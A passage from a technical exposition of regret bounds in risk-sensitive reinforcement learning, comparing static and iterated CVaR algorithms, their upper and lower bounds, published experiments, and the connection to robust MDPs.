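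This also gives a simple bound on the regret of a single episode. Let V be the true expected shortfall of the chosen policy when it starts from budget b̂. The CVaR of the policy is at least b̂ − V/α, since CVaR is the highest such value over all budgets, and the best achievable CVaR is at most b̂ − Ŵ/α. The gap between the two is therefore at most

(V − Ŵ)/α.

The difference V − Ŵ comes from the bonuses and estimation errors at each state and action, weighted by how often the policy visits them. The agent collects data on those same visits, so a large difference cannot last. A state that the policy seldom reaches contributes little, which is why the bound has no factor for rare states.

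With the budget added to the state, the agent still only has to explore S states and A actions, as it would for the average return, even though the budget can take infinitely many values. The next budget is b − r, so an agent that knows the distribution of r also knows how budgets change. The transition probabilities do not depend on the budget, so one observed move from s to s′ improves the estimates for every budget at once.

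### Two ways to set the bonus

The simpler bonus is about √(1/N) and comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of N observations between 0 and 1 can differ from its expected value. A state–action pair that the agent visits n times contributes 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√n, or roughly 2√n, to the sum of all bonuses. The agent makes HK visits over K episodes, and the sum is largest, at about 2√(SAHK), when these visits are spread evenly over the SA pairs. Dividing by α gives a regret of order √(SAHK)/α.

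This is better than the 2022 bound by a factor of S because the bonus only has to cover the error in one number, the expected shortfall after the next move. The earlier method's imaginary state had to cover errors in the probability of every next state.

Wang and colleagues removed the factor √H with a second bonus, based on Bernstein's inequality, that depends on the variance of the observations. If all the possible next states have nearly the same expected shortfall, an error in their probabilities hardly matters and the bonus can be small. The variance depends on the budget, so this bonus does too. The agent also has to compute an upper estimate of the shortfall, in addition to the lower one, to bound how far its estimated variance may be from the true variance.

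The saving comes from the law of total variance. Hoeffding's bonus treats each of the H steps as if the whole shortfall were at stake there. In fact, the variances that the single steps contribute add up to the variance of the shortfall for the episode as a whole. The main term of the regret then becomes

(1/α) × √(SA × Q),

where Q is the sum over the K episodes of the variance of the shortfall at the chosen budget. A shortfall between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1, so Q is at most K and the regret is of order √(SAK)/α. For a fixed α, this is the best possible growth in S, A and K.

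### Why no algorithm can do better than √(SAK/α)

The lower bound starts with a bandit problem, in which an episode is a single choice among A actions. Wang and colleagues consider one action that returns 1 with probability 1 − α and another that returns 1 with probability 1 − α + ε, where both return 0 otherwise. With α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the first action returns 0 in 5% of cases and the second in 4%. The worst 5% of the first action's outcomes are all zeros, so its CVaR is 0. A fifth of the second action's worst 5% are ones, so its CVaR is 0.2. The average returns therefore differ by 0.01 and the CVaRs by 0.2, which is larger by a factor of 1/α = 20.

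Telling the two actions apart takes on the order of α/ε² trials. This is fewer than for two actions that succeed about half the time, because rare failures make the observations less noisy, but the reduction does not offset the larger gap in CVaR. If g = ε/α is that gap, the number of trials is 1/(αg²). For a gap of the same size in average return, about 1/g² trials are always enough, because returns lie between 0 and 1. The agent therefore needs at least about 1/α times as much data to detect a gap in CVaR as to detect the same gap in average return. With K episodes to divide among A actions, it can miss gaps of about √(A/(αK)). If it loses that much in a constant share of the episodes, its regret is of order √(AK/α).

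To extend this to problems with many steps, Wang and colleagues arrange the states as a tree in which each action leads to a different branch and the only reward comes at the end. Every sequence of H actions works like a single action in a bandit with Aᴴ choices. The tree has S = 1 + A + … + Aᴴ⁻¹ states, so Aᴴ − 1 equals (A − 1)S, and the bound becomes √(SAK/α). The proof covers only α below 1/2 and trees of this shape, where A and H determine S.

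The setting of this bound differs slightly from that of CVaR-UCBVI. In the tree, the agent does not know the distributions of the final rewards, but CVaR-UCBVI assumes that it does. We can resolve this by moving the uncertainty into the transitions, so that at the end of each branch the agent moves to a good state worth 1 or a bad state worth 0, with the same probabilities as before. The same argument then holds, with two more states and one more step.

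### The missing factor of √(1/α)

In 2023, the general upper bound of √(SAK)/α was therefore larger than the lower bound by a factor of √(1/α). At α = 0.05, the regret bounds differ by a factor of about 4.5, and the corresponding bounds on the number of episodes needed to bring average regret per episode below a given level differ by a factor of 20.

In the formula with Q, the loss comes from taking the variance of the shortfall to be 1 in each episode. If it were about α, Q would be about αK, and the regret would be (1/α) × √(SA × αK) = √(SAK/α), which is the lower bound. There is good reason to expect a variance this small, because the best budget for a policy is the α-quantile of its return, and the return falls below that quantile with probability at most α. With that budget, the shortfall is zero in all but a fraction α of episodes.

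However, the agent picks its budget from estimates, so the budget may be far from the true quantile. Wang and colleagues could rule this out only by assuming that the return has a probability density of at least some p_min > 0 for every policy and starting budget. The curve that the agent maximises in step 3 then has a well-defined peak for each policy, and a budget with nearly the highest value must lie close to that peak. Under this assumption they obtained √(SAK/α), with p_min affecting only terms that grow more slowly.

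The assumption is strong. In an MDP with finitely many states and fixed rewards, returns have no density, so the assumption excludes every numerical example above and even the tree behind the lower bound. Locating a quantile from data requires some condition of this kind. For a fair coin that returns 0 or 1, the 0.5-quantile is 0, but the median of a sample is 1 about half the time, however many tosses it contains. Wang and colleagues had avoided the problem in bandits, where their algorithm matches the lower bound for every reward distribution because it can compare the observed CVaR of each action directly with the true one. They left open whether a similar approach existed for longer episodes.

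*A Reductions Approach to Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024) shows that almost any optimistic algorithm for the average return can be used for static CVaR if the states include the budget. The regret is then at most 1/α times the original algorithm's regret on the enlarged problem. The result covers a family of risk measures that includes CVaR and the entropic measures, and it applies to some problems with too many states to count. The sharpest bound for CVaR still requires a density bounded from below.

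### How Chen removed the condition

Chen's *Continuity-Free Near-Minimax Leading-Order Regret for CVaR-UCBVI* (August 2026) proved that the 2023 algorithm, unchanged, already achieves the better rate. Chen replaced one step of the analysis, bounding the variance of the shortfall without needing to know where the quantile is.

It begins with a budget of 0. Rewards are never negative, so no return can fall below 0 and the true expected shortfall is zero. The estimate Ŵ lies between zero and the true value, so it is also zero. A budget of 0 therefore always has a value of 0 − 0/α = 0 in step 3.

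The agent chooses the budget b̂ with the highest value, which cannot be less than what a budget of 0 offers. Hence b̂ − Ŵ/α ≥ 0, or

Ŵ ≤ α × b̂ ≤ α,

because budgets do not exceed 1. Whatever budget the agent picks, its estimated shortfall is at most α.

The next step links this average to the variance. Let Y be the shortfall that actually occurs in the episode. It lies between 0 and 1, so Y² is at most Y, and the variance of Y is at most E[Y²], which is at most E[Y]. The true mean E[Y] is the quantity V from above, and it exceeds the estimate Ŵ by V − Ŵ. Putting these together,

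variance of Y ≤ E[Y] ≤ α + (V − Ŵ).

The differences V − Ŵ sum over all episodes to about √(SAHK) plus a term that barely grows with K. For large K, this sum is much smaller than αK, so Q is about αK and the regret is of order √(SAK/α) for every distribution of returns.

A return that is 0 with probability α and 1 otherwise shows why the quantile no longer matters. Every budget between 0 and 1 gives a value of 0, so the data cannot identify a correct one. With a budget of 1, the shortfall is 1 with probability α and 0 otherwise, so its variance is α(1 − α), which is below α as the argument requires. Returns that equal the chosen budget with high probability caused problems in earlier proofs, but when the two are equal the shortfall is zero and adds nothing to E[Y].

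Chen also applies the argument to the 2024 reduction, where it removes the density condition for any optimistic algorithm whose regret scales with the variance of the shortfall.

The table compares the main terms. The last column gives the number that multiplies √K in a problem with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05.

| Result | Condition on returns | Main term | Multiple of √K |
|---|---|---|---|
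| Bastani and colleagues | almost none | √(S³AHK)/α | 4,000 |
| Wang and colleagues, Hoeffding bonus | none | √(SAHK)/α | 400 |
| Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus | none | √(SAK)/α | 126 |
| Wang and colleagues, Bernstein bonus | density at least p_min | √(SAK/α) | 28 |
| Chen, Bernstein bonus | none | √(SAK/α) | 28 |
| Lower bound of Wang and colleagues | two-valued returns in a tree | √(SAK/α) | 28 |

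### Terms that still grow as 1/α

The full bound that Chen proves has two further terms,

(SAHK^¼ + S²AH)/α.

The two extra terms grow more slowly with K than the main term, but they still contain 1/α rather than √(1/α). The main term is the largest only once K exceeds both S²A²H⁴/α² and S³AH²/α, approximately. In the problem from the table, that takes about 6.4 billion episodes. After a million episodes, the main term is about 28,000 and the other two add up to about 333,000. The total is roughly 360,000, compared with 460,000 for the earlier Bernstein bound. These figures leave out constants that would push both bounds far above a million, the maximum possible regret after a million episodes. The theorem determines how regret grows in the long run for a fixed α, but it provides little information about the early stages of learning. If α shrinks as K grows, the extra terms may never become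 negligible. Actual learning may be much faster than the bounds suggest, as it was on the frozen lake.

To keep the budget on a grid, Wang and colleagues round the rewards up to multiples of a spacing η, which adds at most KHη/α to the regret. With their recommended spacing of 1/√K, this addition can reach H√K/α. That grows as fast with K as the main term and can exceed it in long episodes, although they describe it as lower-order. A spacing of 1/K limits the addition to H/α but, by their running-time estimate, takes K times as much computation.

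The sharper bounds also assume that the agent knows the reward distribution for every state and action. This is harmless when a designer has written the reward function, but it rules out tasks where the agent has to discover the rewards by acting. The 2022 algorithm did not need this knowledge, so part of the progress since then comes from solving an easier problem. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study an agent that learns rewards only from human comparisons, up to C of which an adversary may flip. When the transitions are known, the main term of the regret bound still grows as √(K/α), and the flipped comparisons add a penalty proportional to C/α.

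## How much regret does learning under iterated CVaR cost?

A learning agent can still keep its regret to the order of √K under iterated CVaR, but the coefficient of √K is much larger. It contains the smaller of two factors, one that can grow exponentially with the length of the episode and one that depends on how rarely the agent reaches its least accessible state. In the previous section's problem, with 10 states, 4 actions, 10 steps and α = 0.05, the best static bound was about 28√K. On the same scale, the first bound for iterated CVaR is about 40,000√K if every reachable state has a visitation probability of at least 0.001, and about 900,000,000√K without that condition. Some of this difference comes from a looser proof, but lower bounds show that no algorithm can avoid the two factors in general.

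In the bounds below, the return can reach H and the agent knows the rewards. As before, the formulas omit constants and logarithmic factors.

### The algorithm ICVaR-RM

Du and colleagues call their algorithm ICVaR-RM, where RM stands for regret minimisation. It runs the backward recursion for iterated CVaR with estimated probabilities and adds an exploration bonus. Before each episode, the agent computes, from the last step to the first,

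Q̄ₕ(s,a) = r(s,a) + CVaR of V̄ₕ₊₁(s′) + (H/α) × √(L/n),

where s′ follows the observed frequencies of next states after action a in state s. Here n is the number of times the agent has tried a in s, at any step, and L is a logarithm that grows slowly with K, H, S, A and the required confidence. If the result exceeds H, the agent lowers it to H, because no return can be higher. It then sets V̄ₕ(s) to the largest Q̄ₕ(s,a), follows the maximising actions for one episode and adds the new transitions to its counts.

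The agent has no budget to track, and computing each CVaR only requires sorting the next states by value. Planning therefore takes only slightly more computation than it does for the average return.

The bonus covers the error in an estimated CVaR. After n observations, the estimated distribution of next-state values is accurate to within about 1/√n. By the formula of Bastani and colleagues, an error of ε in the distribution function changes the CVaR by at most Hε/α. With high probability, the bonus makes V̄ at least the best achievable value in every state. The regret of an episode is then at most V̄₁(s₁) − V₁(s₁), where V is the true value of the policy the agent follows.

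### Tracing the gap through the episode

At any state, the gap between V̄ and V has three parts. The first is the bonus. The second is the error from applying the estimated probabilities, rather than the true ones, to V̄. This error is up to about √S times the bonus, because V̄ depends on the same data as the estimated probabilities, so the proof has to cover every possible value function at once. The third is the difference between the CVaR of V̄ and the CVaR of V at the next step, both under the true probabilities.

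For the average return, the third part would simply be the average gap at the next step. CVaR is not linear, so Du and colleagues replace this equality with an inequality. Let β(s′) be the probability of next state s′ after the adversary has shifted all the weight to the worst fraction α of next states, ranked by V. Then

CVaR of V̄ − CVaR of V ≤ Σ β(s′) × [ V̄(s′) − V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over the next states.

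Suppose α = 0.5 and three next states have probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 and true values 1, 2 and 3. The worst half consists of the first state and two-thirds of the second, so β is 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and the CVaR is 1.4. If the optimistic values V̄ are 2.5, 2.2 and 3, the second state becomes the worst, and the CVaR rises by 0.92 to 2.32. The right-hand side of the inequality is 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.98.

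The inequality holds because the adversary could still use the old weights β against the new values, which would give 2.38, so its best choice gives at most 2.38. Du and colleagues prove the same result by sorting the next states and tracking which ones enter or leave the worst fraction.

The right-hand side is an ordinary weighted average of the gaps at the next step, so the proof can apply the same argument to each of those gaps, and so on to the end of the episode. The weights multiply along the way. Their product, summed over all routes to a state, is the distorted visitation probability, written w̃ here: the probability of being in that state if every transition landed in the worst fraction α of next states. The gap for the whole episode is then at most

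Σ w̃ₕ(s,a) × 5H√(SL) / (α√n(s,a)),

where the sum runs over all steps, states and actions.

### Two limits on the distortion

The errors are multiplied by the distorted weights w̃, but the agent collects data at the true visitation rate w. In the proofs for static CVaR, the weights equal the visitation rates, so the agent soon collects plenty of data on any state with a large weight. Under iterated CVaR, a state can have a weight of 1 even if the agent hardly ever visits it, so the agent may have little data on it.

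The proof handles this by bounding the ratio w̃/w in two ways. First, the ratio is at most 1/w_min, where w_min is the smallest positive visitation probability over all policies, states and steps, because w̃ is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Second, the adversary can raise the probability of each transition by a factor of at most 1/α. A state at step h is h − 1 transitions from the start, so the ratio is at most 1/α^(h−1), which is at most 1/α^(H−1). States that the agent cannot reach cause no problem, because the adversary cannot create new transitions and so w̃ is zero there too.

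Let R be the smaller of 1/w_min and 1/α^(H−1). Summing over K episodes and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

Σ w̃/√n ≤ √(Σ w̃) × √(Σ w̃/n) ≤ √(KH) × √(R × Σ w/n).

The first factor is √(KH) because the distorted probabilities add up to 1 at each step. In the second, Σ w/n is about SA, up to a logarithm, since each state–action pair contributes roughly 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. The ratio enters the result only through its square root, and the regret is of order

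min{ 1/√w_min, 1/√(α^(H−1)) } × HS√(HAK)/α.

With α = 0.05 and H = 5, 1/α^(H−1) is 20⁴ = 160,000, and its square root, the factor that depends on α, is 400. If w_min is 0.001, the factor that depends on w_min is only about 32, and this smaller factor determines the bound. With milder risk aversion, at α = 0.5 and the same H, the α factor is the smaller one. It is 4 however rare some states are, because the adversary cannot distort the probabilities much in short episodes or at high α.

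The agent does not need to know w_min, which appears only in the analysis. But w_min is pessimistic, because the minimum covers every policy, including absurd ones that reach some state by an unlikely route.

The proof also produces a term of order R × SAH², which contains R instead of √R. The published theorem omits it because it does not grow with K. With α = 0.05, H = 5, A = 5 and w_min = 0.001, the main term overtakes it within the first hundred episodes, so the omission makes little difference there. The main term limits the bound's usefulness more, because even without its constants it stays above KH, the largest possible regret, until K exceeds HS²AR/α². For a problem with 7 states, 2 actions, 9 steps and the same α and w_min, that is about 350 million episodes.

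### A decision that comes up once in 1,000 episodes

Du and colleagues construct two problems to show that the factors are not just a product of the proof. The first is a chain of n states, s₁ to sₙ, that ends in a decision. The agent receives no reward in the chain and leaves it for one of three absorbing states, which give a reward of 1, 0.8 or 0.2 at every remaining step.

In an example with n = 4, H = 9 and α = 0.05, the agent moves along the chain with probability μ = 0.1. From s₁, it moves with probability 0.1 each to s₂, to the state with reward 0.8 and to the state with reward 0.2, and otherwise to the state with reward 1. From s₂ and s₃, it moves to the next state in the chain with probability 0.1 and otherwise to the state with reward 1. Its actions have no effect until it reaches s₄, which happens in one episode in 1,000.

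In s₄, most actions lead with probability 0.05 to the bad state, where the reward is 0.2 per step, and otherwise to the good state, where it is 0.8. One slightly better action leads to the bad state with probability 0.045. Five steps remain, so the total reward is 1 from the bad state and 4 from the good one. For the ordinary actions, the worst 5% of outcomes all come from the bad state, so the CVaR is 1. For the better action, it is (0.045 × 1 + 0.005 × 4)/0.05 = 1.3.

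The full difference of 0.3 carries back to the start. From s₁, the four possible next states are worth 8, 6.4, 1.6 and, for s₂, either 1 or 1.3. State s₂ is the worst of them, and its probability of 0.1 more than covers the worst 5%. The same holds for s₃ and s₄ at the following steps. The value of the whole episode is therefore 1 or 1.3, depending only on the choice in s₄. State s₄ has a distorted visitation probability of 1 and a true visitation probability of 0.001, so the ratio equals its limit of 1/w_min.

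To distinguish a failure rate of 0.045 from one of 0.05, the agent needs on the order of 0.05/0.005² = 2,000 trials of each action. At one trial per 1,000 episodes, this takes two million episodes per action. The agent incurs a regret of 0.3 in every episode in which its policy has the wrong action in s₄, whether or not it reaches s₄, so two million episodes with the wrong policy add up to a regret of 600,000. Better exploration cannot reduce the number of episodes needed, because every policy reaches s₄ equally often. Only a simulator that could start the agent in s₄ would avoid this wait.

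For a general difference η between the failure rates, the agent needs about α/η² trials per action, or Aα/(η² × w_min) episodes for all of them. In K episodes it can therefore miss differences of about √(αA/(w_min × K)), each of which costs it about Hη/α per episode. The regret is then at least of order

H√(AK/(α × w_min)).

The second problem covers the case where α^(H−1) is the larger of the two quantities. The chain now has H − 1 states, and the agent makes each transition along it with probability α, so it reaches the decision with probability α^(H−2). The adversary can raise each of these transition probabilities to 1 by multiplying it by the maximum factor, 1/α. A second chain has an even smaller transition probability, γ, and ends in a harmless state that pays 1. The agent reaches this state with probability γ^(H−1), which makes w_min tiny but doesn't affect the decision. With α =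 0.05, H = 5 and γ = 0.01, 1/√w_min is 10,000, while 1/√(α^(H−1)) is 400. The regret in this problem is at least of order √(AK/α^(H−1)) once K is large enough for the agent to have seen the decision state repeatedly.

Very rare states therefore matter only as far as the adversary can amplify them, and the minimum in the upper bound reflects this.

### What separates the upper and lower bounds

Du and colleagues describe their bounds as nearly matching with respect to K, but the gap between the bounds depends on S, H and α. In the first problem, the upper bound is larger than the lower one by a factor of S√(H/α), which is about 94 for the example's 7 states and 9 steps. In the second problem, the factor is SH√H/α, or roughly 2,500 for its 11 states and H = 5. The bounds therefore leave considerable doubt about how regret depends on S, H and α outside the two critical factors.

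At α = 1, the objective is the average return, for which the best regret bound is known. Both critical factors disappear, and the upper bound becomes HS√(HAK), which is √(HS) times that best bound.

For static CVaR, Wang and colleagues saved a factor of √H by using a Bernstein bonus and the law of total variance. Xu, Gao and He (2023), in *Regret Bounds for Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, explain why this approach does not work for iterated CVaR. When the state includes the budget, static planning optimizes an expected shortfall, so the law applies. The value under iterated CVaR is not an expectation of the total reward, and the shortfalls inside the individual CVaRs do not follow a recursion of their own. A Bernstein bonus can still be used, but with existing proof techniques it does not improve the bound.

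### Bounds for wider families of risk measures

Xu and colleagues study all optimized certainty equivalents, the family of measures of the form

sup over b of { b + E[u(X − b)] },

where u is a concave utility function. If u(t) is t/α for negative t and zero otherwise, this is the formula for CVaR from the first section. Other choices of u give the entropic measures and a version of mean minus variance. The agent applies the measure afresh at every step, as in iterated CVaR.

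For CVaR, their algorithm, OCE-VI, is ICVaR-RM with a smaller bonus. At step h, at most H − h of reward can still follow the next transition, so a bonus proportional to (H − h)/α is enough, where Du and colleagues use H/α throughout. The setting is also slightly harder, because the transition probabilities may differ from step to step and the agent has to keep separate counts for each step. The regret bound for CVaR is

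[ (1/√α)^H − 1 − H(1/√α − 1) ] / (1 − √α)² × S√(AK).

The first term in the brackets soon dominates, so the bound grows exponentially with H, at the same rate as 1/√(α^(H−1)). Xu and colleagues report that the bound improves on the earlier worst-case bound by a factor of H² when α is below about 0.38.

*Regret Bounds for Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz Dynamic Risk Measures*, by Liang and Luo (2023), requires only that a small change in a distribution produces a limited change in its risk value. For CVaR, the limiting factor is 1/α, so if the outcomes fall by 0.01 on average, the CVaR falls by at most 0.01/α. At every step, the proof multiplies the average gap at the next step by this factor. The factors multiply to 1/α^(h−1), without a square root, because the average uses the true probabilities and the ratio w̃/w never appears inside a sum to which the Cauchy–Schwarz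 inequality could apply.

The table shows the four resulting multiples of S√(AK) at α = 0.05. All four are for transition probabilities that may change from step to step, so the bounds of Du and colleagues include an extra factor of √H.

| Bound | H = 5 | H = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, using α^(H−1) | 200,000 | 1.4 billion |
| Du and colleagues, with w_min = 0.001 | 16,000 | 63,000 |
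| Xu and colleagues | 2,900 | 5.3 million |
| Liang and Luo, general bound | 177,000 | 570 billion |

For five steps, the bound of Xu and colleagues is the lowest, even though it uses no information about rare states. For ten steps, knowing that no state is rarer than 0.001 lowers the bound far more than the smaller bonus does. The last row overstates its algorithm's regret. Liang and Luo point out that for CVaR their first algorithm coincides with OCE-VI, so the tighter bound also applies to it.

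Xu and colleagues also prove that for some problems every algorithm has regret of at least order H√(SAHK/α). Unlike the bounds from the two chains, this one grows with S, but it has no exponential factor, so they conclude that an exponential gap in H remains between their upper and lower bounds. For CVaR, however, the lower bound from Du and colleagues' second chain already has the exponential factor, so that factor is unavoidable in the worst case. The upper bound of Xu and colleagues exceeds that lower bound by a factor of about S/(√α × (1 − √α)²), which is 7.4 × S at α = 0.05 and does not grow with H.

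It is absent from the other lower bound because of the type of problem that bound uses. Liang and Luo describe a similar problem in detail. The agent decides when to leave a waiting state, moves through a deterministic tree, and faces a single random draw at the end. With only one draw, the adversary can use its factor of 1/α only once, and iterated CVaR equals static CVaR.

Regret can eventually grow much more slowly than √K if the best action in each state is better than the others by a clear margin. Liang and Luo prove an upper bound that grows as log K and is inversely proportional to the smallest such margin. They also show that, on some problems, regret must grow at least logarithmically for any algorithm that performs reasonably well on all problems. However, their upper bound contains the square of the general multiplier from the table. That square is about 31 billion for α = 0.05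 and H = 5, so the bound is informative only for extremely long runs.

All these results rely on a separate count for every state and action. In 2024, Yu Chen, Du and colleagues extended learning under iterated CVaR to function approximation, where the agent estimates values from features that many states share.

### Finding a good policy and knowing when to stop

In some applications, only the final policy matters, not the agent's performance during learning. For this case, Du and colleagues propose ICVaR-BPI (BPI stands for best policy identification). With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent has to return a policy whose iterated CVaR is within ε of the best achievable, using as few episodes as possible.

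Besides the optimistic values, the agent now computes pessimistic ones by subtracting the bonus instead of adding it. It also computes an upper limit on its error. At each state, this limit is the local estimation error plus a weighted average of the limits at the next states. The average includes only the worst fraction α of next states, as ranked by the pessimistic values. The limit is the distorted sum from the regret proof, with estimates in place of the unknown quantities. When the limit at the start of the episode falls to ε, the agent stops and returns its current policy.

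The number of episodes is at most of order

min{ 1/w_min, 1/α^(H−1) } × H³S²A/(ε²α²).

The factor for rare states appears here without a square root, so with w_min = 0.001, α = 0.05 and H = 5, it is 1,000 instead of 32. The two bounds are consistent, because if regret grows as C√K, the average regret per episode falls to ε after C²/ε² episodes. For the same reason, the factors separating the upper and lower bounds are the squares of those for regret. The two chains show that some problems require at least order H²A/(ε²α × w_min) episodes and others at least A/(ε²α^(H−1)).

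When α is small, w_min determines this bound, because 1/α^(H−1) is then larger than 1/w_min and the bound uses the smaller of the two. The α^(H−1) term determines it when α is large. Du and colleagues explain this correctly for regret but reverse the two cases when discussing this result.

ICVaR-BPI's error limit is more practical than the regret bound because a user can compute it from the data alone, without knowing w_min. The limit certifies the policy when the agent stops. If an important state is hard to reach, the limit stays high and the agent keeps exploring.

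### The experiments

Du and colleagues compared ICVaR-RM with EULER, which maximises the average return, and RSVI2, which maximises an entropic measure, on a small task with layers of states. The basic version has 5 steps, 13 states and 5 actions. Each move takes the agent to one of three states in the next layer, with rewards of 1, 0 and 0.4. Four of the actions lead to the rewards 1 and 0 with equal probability. The fifth leads to the reward 0.4 with probability 0.999 and to 0 otherwise. Over 20 runs of 10,000 episodes at α = 0.05, ICVaR-RM had significantly lower regret than the other two algorithms.

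The comparison favours ICVaR-RM by design. The risky actions have an average reward of 0.5 per move and the safe action just under 0.4, so EULER correctly chooses the risky ones for its own objective. Under iterated CVaR, a risky move is worth 0 because the worst 5% of its outcomes are all zeros, while the safe action is worth 0.98 × 0.4 = 0.392. Over four moves, an agent that always chooses a risky action has a regret of 1.568 per episode, or nearly 15,700 over 10,000 episodes. The result for RSVI2 depends on its risk parameter, since an entropic agent would also choose the safe action if its γ exceeded about 0.83.

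The task also does not distinguish iterated from static CVaR. An agent that always plays safe also has a static CVaR of 1.568, while one that always takes risks has a static CVaR of zero. The experiment therefore supports using a risk-averse objective in this task, but not choosing iterated CVaR over static CVaR.

Du and colleagues also varied α, δ and the size of the problem to compare the results with their theory. They write that regret increased as α or δ increased, and that this matches the bound. However, the bound falls as α rises, because it contains 1/α and possibly 1/√(α^(H−1)). It also falls as δ rises, because allowing a higher chance of failure makes the logarithm smaller. Either the results contradict the predicted trends, or they wrote "increases" where they meant "decreases". The predicted effect of δ is small in any case, since lowering it from 0.5 to 0.00005 makes the bonus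 only about 24% larger.

With the basic settings, L is about 21.9, and the bonus alone exceeds the cap of H until the agent has tried an action L/α², or almost 8,800, times in the same state. Each state in this task can occur only once per episode, so in 10,000 episodes at most one action per state can be tried that often. The estimates for the other four actions and for the state itself stay at H, which leaves all the choices that affect the return tied for the entire run. The published results must therefore come from a smaller bonus than the one in the theorem, or from the way the program broke ties. Researchers often shrink such bonuses, but the guarantee does not cover the smaller ones.

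Liang and Luo repeated the comparison in a similar task with 5 runs per algorithm. Regret grew linearly for RSVI2 and the risk-neutral UCBVI, and sublinearly for their own two algorithms. The better of these, OVI-DRM, builds optimism into the estimated probabilities rather than adding a bonus to the values. It moves some probability from the worst next states to the best one, much as Bastani and colleagues did with an imaginary state. Its proven regret bound is the same as the general bound for the bonus method, so the bounds gave no reason to expect it to do better.

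## Why do rarely reached states matter so much more under iterated CVaR?

A state that the agent visits once in 1,000 episodes has little effect on static CVaR, but it can determine the entire value under iterated CVaR. This is because the two objectives place different limits on the adversary introduced in the first section.

### One limit per trajectory or one per transition

Under static CVaR, the adversary can make each complete trajectory at most 1/α times as likely. The probability of visiting a state is the sum of the probabilities of all trajectories that pass through it, so the adversary can also make a visit at most 1/α times as likely, however late in the episode it occurs.

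Under iterated CVaR, the same limit applies to each transition separately, so the factors can multiply to 1/α^(H−1) over an episode. With α = 0.05 and H = 5, that is 160,000, compared with 20 under static CVaR.

The static adversary can, however, increase the probability of a single transition by a larger factor than the iterated adversary can. In the first section's coin example, with α = 0.5, it halves the probability of the state in which a return of 0 is possible, then raises the probability of the 0 within that state from 0.25 to 1. This is a factor of 4 on one transition, where iterated CVaR allows only 2, which is why static CVaR was the lower of the two values there. Even so, no trajectory became more than twice as likely.

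### The same rare decision under both objectives

In the previous section's nine-step chain, the agent chooses between failure rates of 0.05 and 0.045 once in 1,000 episodes, yet choosing the wrong action adds 0.3 to the regret per episode under iterated CVaR at α = 0.05.

Under static CVaR, the worst 5% of episodes come almost entirely from another part of the problem. In 10% of episodes, the agent moves straight from s₁ to the state that pays 0.2 per step and ends with a return of 1.6. Only 0.005% of episodes pass through s₄ and end badly, with a return of 1. Static CVaR is therefore

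1.6 − 0.00005 × 0.6 / 0.05 = 1.5994

with the wrong action and 1.59946 with the better one. The mistake costs 0.00006 per episode, which is 5,000 times less than under iterated CVaR. Over two million episodes, the regret is 120 instead of 600,000.

More generally, suppose two policies differ only in a state that the agent visits with probability w. The distribution functions of their returns then differ by at most w at every value, so their static CVaRs differ by at most wH/α, by the formula of Bastani and colleagues. The possible loss therefore goes to zero as w does. Iterated CVaR has no such bound in terms of w and α alone.

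The same contrast appears in the regret. After K episodes, the agent has visited the state about Kw times, so its estimates there have errors of about 1/√(Kw). Leaving out the factors that both objectives share, the contribution of these errors to the gap in value is about

- w/α × 1/√(Kw) = √(w/K)/α under static CVaR,
- w̃/α × 1/√(Kw) under iterated CVaR,

where w̃ is the distorted visitation probability. The static contribution shrinks as the state becomes rarer. If the adversary can raise w̃ to 1, the iterated contribution is 1/(α√(Kw)), which grows as the state becomes rarer. At w = 0.001 it is 1,000 times the static one.

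### Iterated CVaR as a robust decision problem

In a robust MDP, the agent doesn't know exactly which environment it will face. It looks for the policy with the highest average return in the worst environment of a given uncertainty set. Deng and colleagues show that iterated CVaR is a problem of this kind. For each state s and action a, the uncertainty set contains every distribution p̄ over next states that satisfies

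p̄(s′) ≤ p(s′|s,a) / α for every next state s′.

Each state-action pair has its own set, and the adversary's choice for one pair doesn't restrict its choices for the others. Researchers call such sets rectangular. Because the choices are independent, the backward recursion can find the worst distribution for one pair at a time. Under static CVaR, a large factor on one transition limits how large the others can be, and the changing risk level in the method of Chow and colleagues was meant to track this limit.

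Because of this equivalence, iterated CVaR can also be read as a lower bound on average return when transition probabilities increase by a limited factor. Suppose an agent trains in a simulator and later works in an environment where no transition is more than 1/α times as likely as in the simulator. Its average return there is at least the iterated CVaR computed for the simulator. The guarantee does not cover environments with transitions that the simulator lacks, because 1/α times zero is still zero.

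### Transitions that never occur in training

Other uncertainty sets include new transitions, which can make learning by interaction impossible. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (Lu, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) mainly studies sets based on total variation distance. A set of radius ρ lets the adversary move up to ρ of probability from some next states to any others, including states the agent could never reach in training.

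In Lu and colleagues' example, a good state gives a reward of 1 per step, a bad state gives none, and each episode lasts three steps. In training, the agent starts in the good state and always stays there. In the bad state, one action is more likely than the other to lead back to the good state, but the agent never tries either. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.9 and 0.5, and ρ is 0.1. The adversary sends the agent to the bad state with probability 0.1 after the first step, so a policy that takes the worse action there loses 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 per episode. The problem has two versions, which differ in which action is better, and the agent can only guess which one it faces. In at least one of them, it loses an average of at least 0.02 per episode, however long it trains. Lu and colleagues extend the example to longer episodes and prove that regret can be at least of order ρHK, which is linear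 in K.

This example cannot arise under CVaR's uncertainty set, because the adversary cannot create the missing transition. Lu and colleagues point out that learning remains just as hard under total variation if the transition to the bad state has a tiny positive probability, such as 2^(−H). Under iterated CVaR, the adversary could raise this probability to at most 2^(−H)/α. An exponentially large distortion requires a series of unlikely transitions, as in the chains of Du and colleagues, and even then regret eventually grows as √K.

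To make learning possible under total variation, Lu and colleagues assume that the worst state has a value of zero. The adversary then moves probability from the best next states to zero-value states, where the agent's decisions make no difference. With ρ = 1 − α, it removes the best 1 − α of the distribution, so only the worst fraction α contributes, adding α × CVaR. The total variation problem is thus equivalent to iterated CVaR with an extra discount of α at every step.

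Lu and colleagues use this equivalence to prove a regret bound for CVaR's own uncertainty set. If later rewards are discounted by a factor γ per step and γ is at most α, the regret is at most of order

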